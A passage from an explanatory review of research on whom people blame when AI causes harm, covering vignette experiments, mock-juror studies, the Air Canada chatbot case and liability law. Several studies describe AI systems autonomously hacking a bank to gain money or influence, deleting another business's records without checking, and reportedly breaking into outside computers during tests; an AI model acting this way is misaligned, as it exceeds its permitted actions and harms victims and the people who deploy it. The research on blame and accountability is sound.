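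One possible reason is that the original feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving a fake slider was useful because it brought up new posts, even if in random order. In the new experiment, people could scroll for the whole minute and had less need of a slider. Another possible reason is that the slider started switched off, and only 28% of the people with the fake one used it. In further tests, people browsed their own Twitter feeds, and more than half of those with a slider used it, but the effect on satisfaction was still small.

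Hsu and colleagues also tried to explain the remaining effect. The random feed and the swap button made no real difference, so neither novelty nor the pleasure of clicking seems to be the cause. The small gain appeared among people who used a slider, real or fake, and was associated with feeling in control. In the researchers' model, using the fake slider raised the chance that someone felt in control from 8% to 12%. They concluded that people probably liked the feed more because they expected the slider to improve it, though they did not measure these expectations directly.

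*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants that cast doubt on the general idea that having a choice makes people overestimate their control. Some earlier studies had suggested that people feel luckier when they choose their own lottery ticket, even though every ticket has the same chance. In the new experiments, choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances. A fake feed control differs from a lottery ticket because it is labelled as having an effect. Read cautiously, the three papers suggest that a dummy control can make some people feel slightly more in charge but does not reliably make them much happier.

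People can also misunderstand what real controls do. Earlier work by Hsu found that some Facebook users wrongly thought opting out of personalised advertisements also stopped the company from tracking them. Facebook also let people limit their data to "Friends Only" but still passed it on to outside apps that those friends used, which led to a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement.

Believing they are in control also affects how people explain a bad result. In the 2018 experiment, people often held themselves responsible when the feed did not turn out as they expected, even if the control they had used worked randomly.

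## Whom do people blame when AI causes harm?

In experiments, people blame an AI system more when they read that the system itself chose the harmful step. They seldom stop blaming the humans, though, and a company that released the system carelessly tends to get more blame than the system does. Most of this research uses vignette experiments, so it is better evidence of how descriptions of AI affect blame than of how people's existing beliefs do.

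### From harm to blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) presents the Path Model of Blame, in which people decide whether someone is at fault by answering a series of questions. They first notice that something bad has happened and ask whether a person or other agent caused it. If not, they assign little or no blame. If so, they ask whether the agent did it on purpose. For an intentional act, they consider the agent's reasons. For an unintentional one, they ask whether the agent had a duty to prevent it and, if so, whether the agent could have done so. According to the review *Moral judgment as information processing*, people can take these steps by intuition or by careful thought.

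A letting agency turned Ana down because its software confused her with another woman. If she applied the model to the software's developer, she would probably blame it. The developer helped cause the mistake by matching people by name alone. Although it did not intend to harm her, a firm that sells screening software has a duty to guard against false matches, and it could have done so by checking dates of birth. She might excuse the clerk who turned her down if the agency allowed ten seconds for each applicant, since the clerk then had a duty to check but no real chance to do it.

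Beliefs about control can change the answer at each step. Someone who thinks the software runs without human influence may not see the developer as a cause at all. Someone who thinks the software decided to reject Ana may attribute an intention to it. The belief that software teaches itself probably matters most for the questions about duty and capacity, where it could reduce or increase blame. Someone who thinks nobody decides what the software learns might conclude that the developer could hardly have prevented this mistake and deserves less blame. But the same person might think that a firm has a duty not to sell software it can't control, and blame it more.

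Psychologists disagree about whether people answer the questions in this order. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a response to the theory, argues that people may go back and forth between blame, causes and thoughts about what might have happened instead. *Moral, Cognitive, and Social* (2012), an earlier chapter by Malle and colleagues, contrasts accounts in which people work out what someone was thinking before blaming them with accounts in which blame comes first. If blame can come first, a tenant already angry with the agency may decide for that reason that its staff control the software. A survey showing that people who blame the company also think it controls its AI doesn't show which opinion came first.

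### Who decided to hack the bank?

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with paid online participants from the UK and the US. In most versions of their story, a widely used AI hacks hundreds of accounts at an invented bank after a conversation with a user named Henry Brown. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the losses. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without each party. Each party had its own scale, so participants could blame everyone heavily.

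Fifty people read the basic version, in which Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and it works out on its own that hacking is the best way. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. Intent or foresight came up in 26% of their explanations, autonomy in 20% and the breaking of a norm in 18%.

In the next experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions of the story. In the first, Brown orders the AI to hack the bank. In the second, he asks only for money and lets the AI decide how to get it. In the third, he asks for nothing but tells the AI about his political plans, and it concludes that money would increase its own influence and robs the bank. A later experiment added a developer to two of these stories. The table shows the average blame.

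| What happens in the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | |
| User orders the hack, developer had ignored its own test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack, developer had not tested it properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

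Blame for the AI rose from 47 to 74 when it chose the means itself, and blame for Brown fell from 87 to 50. Letting the AI choose the goal as well changed the averages by a point at most, though with just over 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. People apparently cared whether the AI had chosen the crime, but not whether it had also chosen the goal. They still gave Brown a blame rating of 49 when he had only talked about his plans.

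The fall in Brown's blame is weak evidence of how people judge AI. The version with the order calls him "a malicious user" who wants to rob a bank, while in the other version he makes an innocent request. People would blame him less for the innocent request no matter whom or what he asked. The rise in the AI's blame is more informative because the AI breaks into the same bank in both versions. But an AI that chooses the crime itself seems to intend it in a way that an AI under orders does not, so the experiment can't separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of apparent intention.

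### The same deed by a human and a machine

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles in the stories, so that an AI tells Brown to make money, either by hacking the bank or by whatever means he likes, and Brown does the hacking. They compared the answers of 160 new participants with those from the previous experiment.

| What the party did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the other to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
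| Hacked the bank on the other's orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asked the other only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack the bank and did it | 94 | 74 |

People blamed the human more than the AI in every role, by between 20 and 40 points. The gap was widest when the human or AI was following orders and narrowest when it chose the crime itself. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think of a human as free to refuse an order, so a person who obeys seems to share the intention behind it, while an AI that obeys seems to have had no choice. This explanation fits the ratings, but Carro and Lagnado did not ask participants how much control they thought the human or the AI had.

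The comparison has some weaknesses. The two groups were recruited separately, and the later group was about seven years older on average. The swapped story is also hard to take seriously, since the AI wants the money for its own political campaign. Readers may have thought Brown should have known better than to listen to it.

### Adding a developer

People blamed the developer heavily, whether it had seen in tests that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway (78) or had failed to test it to professional standards (82). When the AI chose to hack, they blamed the developer more than either the AI or Brown. They also thought the developer could have foreseen the losses about as well as the AI, even though the developer did not know that Brown would ask for money.

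Adding the developer to the story did not significantly change blame for the AI. Blame for Brown fell from 50 to 36 in the story where he asks only for money, although this version adds that he went out for groceries and left the AI unsupervised. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human changes how people judge the other humans but not how they judge the AI.

The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because Brown got 50 in the version that mentions his political campaign, and the version with the developer leaves this out. In the first experiment, which didn't mention the campaign either, he got 45. Measured from 45, the fall is about 9 points.

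The final experiment described the AI as two components, a language model that plans the hack and a tool that carries it out. When the AI chose to hack, participants rated the language model's blame at 70, the tool's at 79 and Brown's at only 28, although he had done nothing different. Describing an AI's parts in more detail may therefore reduce the blame people place on its user, even when they can blame everyone as much as they like.

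In both stories the developer had clearly done something wrong, so the ratings do not show how people would judge a careful developer whose system did something no test had predicted. A belief that AI teaches itself should matter most in that case.

### When nobody knows who made the mistake

When something goes wrong, it is often unclear who made which decision. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, studied such cases in four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team that handled loan applications at a bank. One member was human, and the other was either a human colleague or an AI system. An internal audit found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but the story did not say which member was at fault.

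Participants divided responsibility between the two team members with a slider, so giving more to one meant giving less to the other. In the first experiment, people imagined that they were on the team. They held themselves more responsible when their partner was an AI (48 points out of 100) than when it was a human (41), but still gave the AI slightly more than half.

In another experiment, 602 people judged someone else's team. The human got about 65 points when paired with an AI and 51 to 54 when paired with another human. It made no clear difference whether the team had falsified clients' finances or merely put the wrong numbers on some files. When the researchers compared the two viewpoints directly, people were easier on themselves than on an employee called Jo, but having an AI teammate raised the human's share by 9 or 10 points in both cases.

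Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is perceived autonomy. People rated the human as having much more freedom to act than the AI, and in a statistical model this difference accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the AI raised the human's responsibility. People also rated the teammate's mental abilities, such as planning, remembering and telling right from wrong. They credited the AI with less of a mind than the human, but those ratings did not explain how they divided the responsibility.

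The evidence that autonomy causes the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The researchers did not vary how much freedom the AI had. They asked about it after people had assigned responsibility, so some may have called the AI constrained to justify their answer. They also used similar sliders for both questions and had not registered their hypotheses in advance.

People also disagreed more than the averages show. Most people divided responsibility almost evenly between two human employees, but answers spread about twice as widely when the team included an AI, and some people must have put most of the responsibility on the AI. This would be expected if the story left details out and people filled them in with different ideas about AI.

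These results are compatible with those of the bank-hacking experiments, in which participants read that the AI chose to commit the crime. The team experiments left open whether the AI chose its actions, and many people seem to assume that an AI at work does what its employer set it up to do. Because participants had to rely on their own folk theories, the team experiments come closer to testing those theories.

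### Names, hobbies and the word "AI"

A company can make an AI seem more like a person without changing what it does. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested whether this affects blame, using stories based on real incidents. In one, a photo service labels pictures of African Americans as gorillas. In another, a university's software puts high-status staff ahead of others for Covid vaccines.

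Joo first asked 180 people to rate how much of a mind the AI had and to divide 100% of the responsibility between it, the programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point they gave the AI's mind on a seven-point scale, people assigned the AI about 4 percentage points more responsibility and the company about 3 points less. This is only a correlation, so Joo then varied the description, presenting the vaccine software to some readers as a tall 30-year-old man named Tay who liked hiking and *Star Wars*. These readers credited it with more of a mind than other readers did, and blamed it more.

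The company's blame did not fall in this experiment, in which people rated each party separately. It fell only when the shares had to total 100%, so that giving more blame to the AI meant giving less to someone else. A third study, about an AI that showed violent videos to a small child, also required the shares to total 100%. It had only 101 participants, and Joo used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. With the usual two-sided test, neither the rise in the AI's blame nor the fall in the company's would have been significant. In all three studies, the AI got less blame than the company.

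Joo collected these answers in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and people may now need less encouragement to see a mind in a chatbot. The last study's description of the AI also mixed personality with an explicit claim of autonomy. It called the AI "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar, but also said that it was aware of its situation and could make intentional decisions.

In some cases, people seem to hold a system responsible just because it is called "AI". Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver whose car has an AI assistant that can warn of danger but does not steer or brake. People rated how far they agreed that each was responsible, from −100 to 100. When the car crashed, they rated the AI 47 points higher if it had been active than if it had not, and the driver 28 points lower, but the AI's rating was still far below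 the driver's. When the driver avoided the crash, people gave an active AI about as much responsibility as the driver, so it got much more credit than blame. Whether the assistant spoke or made the steering wheel vibrate made no difference.

A further 194 people read almost the same crash story, but with a warning system that did not use AI. Whether this system was active made no significant difference in the main analysis. However, the driver's average rating was still 17 points lower when the system was active, and the researchers ran the two studies separately, so the contrast with the AI system is somewhat uncertain. People described both systems as mere tools but gave only the AI a share of the responsibility. Someone can evidently call AI just a tool and still treat it as partly responsible, so it is risky to predict blame from survey answers about what AI is.

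### Does the grammar matter?

Technology companies often make the AI the subject of the sentence, as in "Gemini can understand, explain and generate high-quality code". Earlier research on accidents suggests that such wording could affect blame. People blamed a Mrs Smith more for setting fire to a tablecloth if they read that she "toppled the candle" than if they read that "the candle toppled", although the rest of the story made clear that she had knocked it.

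*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an experiment using a story about a chatbot called Dr. A.I., whose dangerous cold cure put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The 122 student participants then rated the responsibility of the chatbot, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

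The average ratings hardly differed between the two wordings. The chatbot got 50 with the active wording and 49 with the other, and the company got 72 and 69. Effects appeared only in statistical models that also included students' self-reported experience with AI. In these models, the active wording made students with little experience hold the chatbot more responsible. Petersen and Almor also report that it made people hold the company less responsible, whatever their experience. But the company's average was slightly higher with the active wording, and the basic effect of wording in such a model normally applies only to people at one level of experience. The finding about the company needs a larger study before anyone relies on it.

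The two stories differed in content as well as grammar, because only the active version describes an error. The clearer result is that students with less experience blamed the chatbot more. The least experienced quarter gave it an average of 60, and the most experienced quarter gave it 34. This is a correlation, and most of the students rated their experience as very low, but it fits the idea that people who know little about AI more easily see it as an agent.

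*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommender systems. Half of the readings used human terms, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", and half used plainer ones, such as "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible they were for various harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

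The human terms made little or no difference to the rankings. The researchers used a statistical method that can provide evidence that an effect is absent, and it favoured no effect for all three parties when they combined the results for the two technologies. For language models alone, the results for the user and the AI were inconclusive. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. They became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but their rankings of the user and the developer stayed much the same.

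A ranking from one to three can miss small differences in blame, because someone who blames the AI a little more may still put it last. Participants also read about AI in general and then judged separate stories, whereas Petersen and Almor changed the account of the harm itself. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that years of such language might have an effect that one session does not. For now, the evidence that blame depends on an explicit statement that the AI chose the harmful act is much stronger than the evidence that it depends on the choice of verbs.

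### Why the results conflict

Research on automated cars is mixed on whether people blame the machine more. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reports that one experiment found people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both made mistakes. Franklin and colleagues, by contrast, found more blame for automated drivers in every situation they tested. Carro and Lagnado cite a later study by Mei and colleagues that also found people blamed the automated system more than humans.

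Studies of AI in settings other than cars disagree in the same way. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Stuart and Kneer found that, in a story set in farming, people blamed a robot somewhat less than a human or a company for the same decision. People also blamed the robot less when its decision caused harm than when it did not, the reverse of how they usually judge humans. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports that people blamed human and AI advisers about equally for bail decisions, and suggests that they saw both as causes of the outcome.

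Some of the conflict comes from different comparisons. People blamed the AI that chose to hack the bank more than Brown, who had only asked for money (74 against 50), but less than a human who made the same choice (74 against 94). One could accurately report either that people blame AI more than humans or that they blame it less, so neither claim means much unless one knows whom the researchers compared the AI with and what that person had done.

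The response format also affects the results. When sliders or percentages must add up to a fixed total, as in the studies by Joo and by Nyilasy and colleagues, assigning more blame to the AI means assigning less to someone else. Separate scales avoid this, so they are better for finding out whether people who blame the AI really excuse the company.

The Path Model may explain the results of the car experiments. A human who shares the driving has a duty to watch the road and can often take over, so when both the human and the machine make a mistake, people may blame the human for not doing what a careful driver would have done. A passenger in a self-driving car may have neither the duty nor the chance to intervene. If the experiments differed in how much the human could do, that may be why they differed in blame. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments used different stories.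 Only a study that varied the human's chance to intervene and kept everything else the same could confirm it.

People may also blame AI to protect themselves. Joo cites research by Dong and Bocian in which people who worked with an AI took responsibility for good results and blamed the AI for bad ones. In the bank-loan experiments, people took more responsibility when working with an AI than with a human colleague. Both findings can hold, because a person may shift blame to an AI after a failure and still find a human colleague easier to blame. But Dong and Bocian's participants had only whatever stake in the outcome the study gave them, and nobody in the loan experiments risked a job.

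### Would it matter if the system taught itself?

None of these experiments varied only whether a system learns by itself. Carro and Lagnado varied who picked the goal and the means, but an agent can choose its own means without teaching itself anything. One of Joo's stories says that the photo software learned from examples, but everyone who read the story saw that line, so the experiment can't show how the sentence affected blame.

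A direct test would be simple to run. Two groups could read about the same letting agency and the same mistake about Ana. One group would learn that the developer fixed the software's rules before selling it, and the other that the software kept adjusting its rules after every application. Neither version would describe the software as wanting or deciding anything. If the second group blamed the developer less, they probably thought the developer could not have prevented the mistake. If they blamed the developer more, they probably thought it had a duty to monitor a system that changes.

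The existing results give a slight reason to expect more blame. When the AI in the bank story surprised everyone, people still blamed its developer heavily for not testing it properly. But in that story, proper tests could have caught the problem. People who believe that a system rewrites itself after release may not think any test could.

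## What happens to accountability when people blame the machine?

A court can't make an AI system pay damages, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. If a juror thinks an AI was 15% at fault for a loss, some person or company has to pay that 15%, or the victim goes without it. The company that put the AI into service could take on the whole share. But in an experiment from November 2026, mock jurors often shifted some of it to the AI's user or to the victim, which the researchers call blame leakage.

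### Dividing the fault twice

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* reports a study in which 199 paid participants, all Americans with at least a bachelor's degree, judged invented lawsuits. They first learned a simplified legal test, under which an act counts as fault only if it was careless, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and a reasonable observer could have foreseen that kind of harm.

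Each person judged two of four stories. In each, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the AI's user and Z Inc., the company that developed and deployed the AI.

- **Kidnapping:** A fan of an influencer faked recordings of her begging for rescue, one of them with the AI. A scammer played one of the recordings to her husband, who paid up without calling her.
- **Diet:** A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast. He ignored the AI's warning to see a doctor and ended up in hospital.
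- **Novel:** An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to the AI to get feedback. The company trained a new version on it, strangers got the AI to reproduce long passages, and the publisher cancelled the book.
- **Deleted records:** A restaurant owner asked the AI to fix his slow website. It made space by deleting the records of a shop that shared the server.

Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Real verdict forms leave the AI out from the start, so court records can't show how much fault jurors would have assigned to it.

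Of the 190 people who passed a reading check on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. The AI was given some of the fault in 97 of the 389 usable answers. This happened in 40% of the answers about the novel and 37% of those about the deleted records, but in only 16% for the kidnapping and about 10% for the diet. The researchers had written the last two stories so that the company did not contribute to the harm.

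When jurors could no longer assign fault to the AI, they shifted some of its share to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 answers (73%). Only the user's share rose in 31 answers, only the victim's in 23, and both in 17. This count is based on the assumption that the company should take on the AI's entire share, so it includes jurors who merely scaled up the other three shares to total 100%. American courts commonly do the same when one defendant is bankrupt. The victim or the user received more fault than proportional scaling would give them in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

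The 27% is the safer figure, though some of these people may just have changed their minds. No group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so nobody knows how many answers would have shifted anyway. Participants also worked alone online, without lawyers or other jurors to argue with. Some shifted the blame to where the researchers thought it might belong. One wrote that if a machine can't be accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

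The paper cites research on civil juries by Valerie Hans, who found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people. That suspicion would explain some of the blame that shifted from the AI to the people it harmed, but the experiment did not test this.

Seeing a mind in AI had little to do with blaming it. At the end of the study, the mock jurors rated how far the AI systems they use every day can plan and control themselves, and how far they can feel pain and pleasure. These ratings had correlations of 0.12 and 0.11 with the AI's share of the fault, and neither was clearly different from zero. Joo found a stronger link in an earlier study, which asked about the mind of the AI in the story instead. Two-thirds of the mock jurors also gave AI the lowest possible rating on both questions about feelings, so there was little variation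 to correlate with blame.

Some jurors commented instead on the AI's independence. Juror 145 gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted records because it had acted "without checking with anyone first", and did not separately blame the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Juror 15 gave the AI 35% but noted that it could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to". These comments fit the evidence that people blame an AI more when they think it chose the harmful act, but they are too few to show how common either view was.

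### What the leak costs the victim

Three jurors gave identical first answers about the novel: 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor who uploaded the book, and 15% to the AI. Each then dealt with the AI's 15% differently. The table shows their second answers and what each would mean for a loss of $100,000.

| | Author's fault | Company's fault | Editor's fault | Author can recover | Company's own share |
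|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Juror 99 | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Juror 33 | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The amounts follow from comparative negligence, which reduces a victim's compensation by their own percentage of fault. Juror 167 moved all the AI's fault to the company, so the author could recover $90,000. Juror 99 scaled up everyone's share of the fault. Juror 33 raised the author's fault from 10% to 25% and even lowered the company's, which cost the author $15,000 on the same facts.

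The author may not collect even the $75,000, because under proportionate liability each defendant pays only their own share. If the editor has no money, the author collects $30,000 from the company under Juror 33's verdict and $55,000 under Juror 167's.

Other rules can make small changes in fault matter much more. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole award from any defendant at fault, so the author could get $90,000, $88,000 or $75,000 from the company alone. Some American states apply this rule only to defendants with at least 51% of the fault. In those states, Juror 167's verdict would make the company liable for the whole award, but Juror 99's would not, because it gives the company only 47% of the fault. A few states keep contributory negligence, which bars a victim with any fault from recovering anything, so the author would get nothing in all three cases.

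The researchers propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. This would help when people shift blame from the AI to a user who can't pay, but not when they shift it to the victim, so Juror 33's author would still lose the $15,000.

One objection to such rules is that a sympathetic jury might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim can collect. To test this, the researchers taught participants some rules on dividing liability, then asked them to divide the fault a third time, with a calculator showing who would pay what. Among people taught a rule with a threshold, only 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in a group taught rules without one. One participant cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to recover money, and another raised the company's from 10% to 51%. None of those who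 explained such a change mentioned the money.

Pooling the four rules, the researchers estimated that thresholds made an outcome favourable to the victim about 4 percentage points more likely, so jurors may adjust their findings of fact slightly in the victim's favour. The estimates for individual rules were too uncertain to rule out larger effects; for the 51% threshold, the plausible range ran from slightly below zero to 15 points.

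### The nearest human

Blame can also fall on the human operator nearest to an automated system, even when they had little control over its failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the system and, indirectly, the people who designed and ran it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted. A valve stuck open and drained the cooling water. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and the reading the operators relied on wrongly suggested there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging problem that set off the accident but had kept the reactor running. Still, one front-page headline was "Nuclear Accident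 Blamed Primarily on Human Error", and the presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

The operators did make the accident worse by switching off the pumps, but Elish argues that focusing on their mistake hides the role of the designers who left out the gauge and the managers who cut corners on maintenance. The same question of blame arose in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

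Blame leakage begins when someone blames the machine, but a crumple zone can form without that. The two can have similar results. The Chinese couriers blame the platform's system but pay the fines themselves, and people held the bank employees more responsible when their teammate was an AI.

Historical cases can show how newspapers told a story, but not how much blame readers would have given the operators if the design had been better. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) tested something close to this, using stories in which a hospital's AI triage system wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the AI, the nurse who worked with it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

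In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse had to approve each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no part in the decision. The AI got about the same rating in all three versions. People also made little distinction between a nurse who had to approve decisions and one who only supervised, although lawyers and regulators put great weight on that difference. The ratings of all three human parties changed markedly when the system decided alone, and the nurse's changed most. So people notice whether the operator had any say, which a crude version of the crumple-zone idea would not predict.

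The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied how well the hospital had set up the system. In the good version, the AI responded to the reasons that staff would consider decisive, and at least one person understood its abilities and limits. The bad version failed on both points. People held the IT staff and the board more responsible when the set-up was bad, but they did not hold the nurse any less responsible.

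The increase was modest, with the set-up explaining about 2% of the variation in the IT staff's ratings and 3% in the board's after controlling for the nurse's role. The nurse's blame did not fall, which is arguably the more important finding because it means that exposing a bad design may add culprits without clearing the operator. That might change in court, where the shares of blame must add up to 100%.

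### Companies that point at the machine

Companies sometimes defend themselves by presenting the machine as independent. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small disputes.

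In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and he rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada had also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

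Air Canada's two arguments would have shifted the blame first to the machine and then to the customer, much as some of the mock jurors did. Its lawyers could have argued that the chatbot was independent without believing it. The case concerned a small sum and the ruling doesn't bind higher courts, but it shows that a tribunal can reject the argument in a few lines.

Other companies defend themselves by playing down the AI's role. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, describe a 2023 class action against the American insurer UnitedHealth. The families of dead patients allege that software called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company knew the software had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the software was only a guide and human reviewers made all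 the decisions. The case was ongoing when Killoran and Park wrote.

A company that says the AI made a decision is trying to distance itself from that decision. If it says a human reviewer decided, the public may blame the reviewer instead of the company. Neither argument necessarily protects the company in court, because employers are generally liable for their employees' mistakes at work.

*Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) found little sign that people give up on justice when they think only an algorithm is to blame. This survey experiment for RAND, an American research organisation, asked people about decisions on jobs and unemployment made by either an algorithm or a human. People judged the algorithm more harshly for the same decision, mainly because they thought it less accurate and less transparent. If anything, they were slightly more willing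 to take legal action against the algorithm's decision. But it is easier to say this in a survey than to do it, and if the allegation about UnitedHealth is right, hardly any patients appealed.

### Rules that keep the fault with people

When an employee at fault can't pay, courts can already add the employee's share of the fault to the employer's. In one Pennsylvania case cited in the mock-juror paper, a jury gave an employee 19% of the fault and the employer 45%. The court combined them, and the 64% total passed the 60% threshold at which Pennsylvania can make one defendant liable for the full award. If courts treated an AI like an employee, its 15% of the fault in the case of the novel would go to the company automatically, as in Juror 167's answer.

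The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) divides fault between companies. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions, including those about jobs, loans and home rentals. It replaces the state's earlier AI law, which had drawn a federal lawsuit, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

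Suppose Ana, the tenant whom a letting agency rejected because its software confused her with another woman, lived in Colorado. Suppose also that the software made such mistakes more often with Hispanic applicants, and that a court found this to be unlawful discrimination. The court would divide the fault between the agency and the software's developer according to how far each was to blame, and would assign none to the AI or the clerk. The act prevents the agency from using automated decision-making as a defence. It also bars a court from assigning part of the liability to Ana unless existing law allows it.

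Ana could still lose money. The act does not create joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits. If a court awarded her $10,000 and found the agency 60% at fault and the now-bankrupt developer 40%, she might collect only $6,000. The developer would not be liable under these provisions if the agency had used the software in a way the developer had not intended or advertised.

If the mistake was not discrimination, these rules on dividing fault would not apply. The agency would have to tell Ana within 30 days what part the software had played, and let her ask for a correction and, where commercially reasonable, a human review. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the software and not simply accept its output, so a clerk with ten seconds for each applicant would not qualify. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, so Ana could not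 sue over a breach.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes companies strictly liable for defects, so a victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either.

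The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer generally can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose later from software it still controls, so claiming that the system taught itself the behaviour would be a poor defence.

But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for work, so it would not help Ana or the shop owner whose business records disappeared. Courts can still reduce compensation if the victim was partly at fault, which allows the kind of leakage that cost Juror 33's author $15,000.

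### Blaming AI as a clue

Killoran and Park argue that the public's blaming of AI can be useful. They agree that an AI can't be responsible, and that saying "the algorithm made the decision" can shield the people who designed and deployed it. But they think dismissing blame as scapegoating discards information about what went wrong. They sort complaints into three kinds.

| Complaint | Example | What it may point to |
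|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | The developer or deployer has explained too little |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | The institution has given the system too much authority |
| Condemnation | "It should never allow that to happen" | The system has crossed a moral or safety line |

Juror 145's complaint that the AI had deleted the records without checking with anyone identified a real fault in the product. But Juror 145 put the blame on the AI and none on the company, although the jurors had read that the company could easily have built a feature that asked for consent before deleting files. An investigator would have learned more from the complaint than from the percentages.

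Killoran and Park's article is an opinion piece, and they did not test whether sorting complaints in this way leads investigators to the right cause. People may also misdescribe what happened. Someone who says the system would not let them change a decision may not have found the button. Complaints are a better guide to where to look than to who is at fault, and they are useful only if someone at the institution is responsible for following them up.

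Whom the public appears to blame also depends on the options a survey offers. In August 2026, after reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during internal tests, YouGov asked the British public who bore the most responsibility for such incidents. Most (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the AI, 14% the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems the AI had entered, while 14% did not know. People over 65 were more likely than others to choose the individual researchers or engineers (21%).

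These answers add up to 99%, and none of them is "the AI itself". Rounding can account for the missing 1%, so respondents almost certainly did not have that option. The poll is therefore closer to the second round of the mock-juror experiment than to the first, and it can't show that the British don't blame AI. In the Wisconsin survey, which did ask about the systems themselves, most of the American respondents held generative AI responsible.

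The poll is better evidence that people want companies to pay. In it, 64% said companies should be legally liable for damage caused by their AI, and 61% wanted stricter government regulation of testing. Fewer supported independent audits before release (42%) or voluntary codes (24%). The mock-juror paper cites a similar result by Lima and colleagues, whose respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. People can evidently blame an AI and still want its maker to pay, but a juror who has to divide 100% of the fault can't record the second opinion separately.

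## Do folk theories make people trust AI too much or too little?

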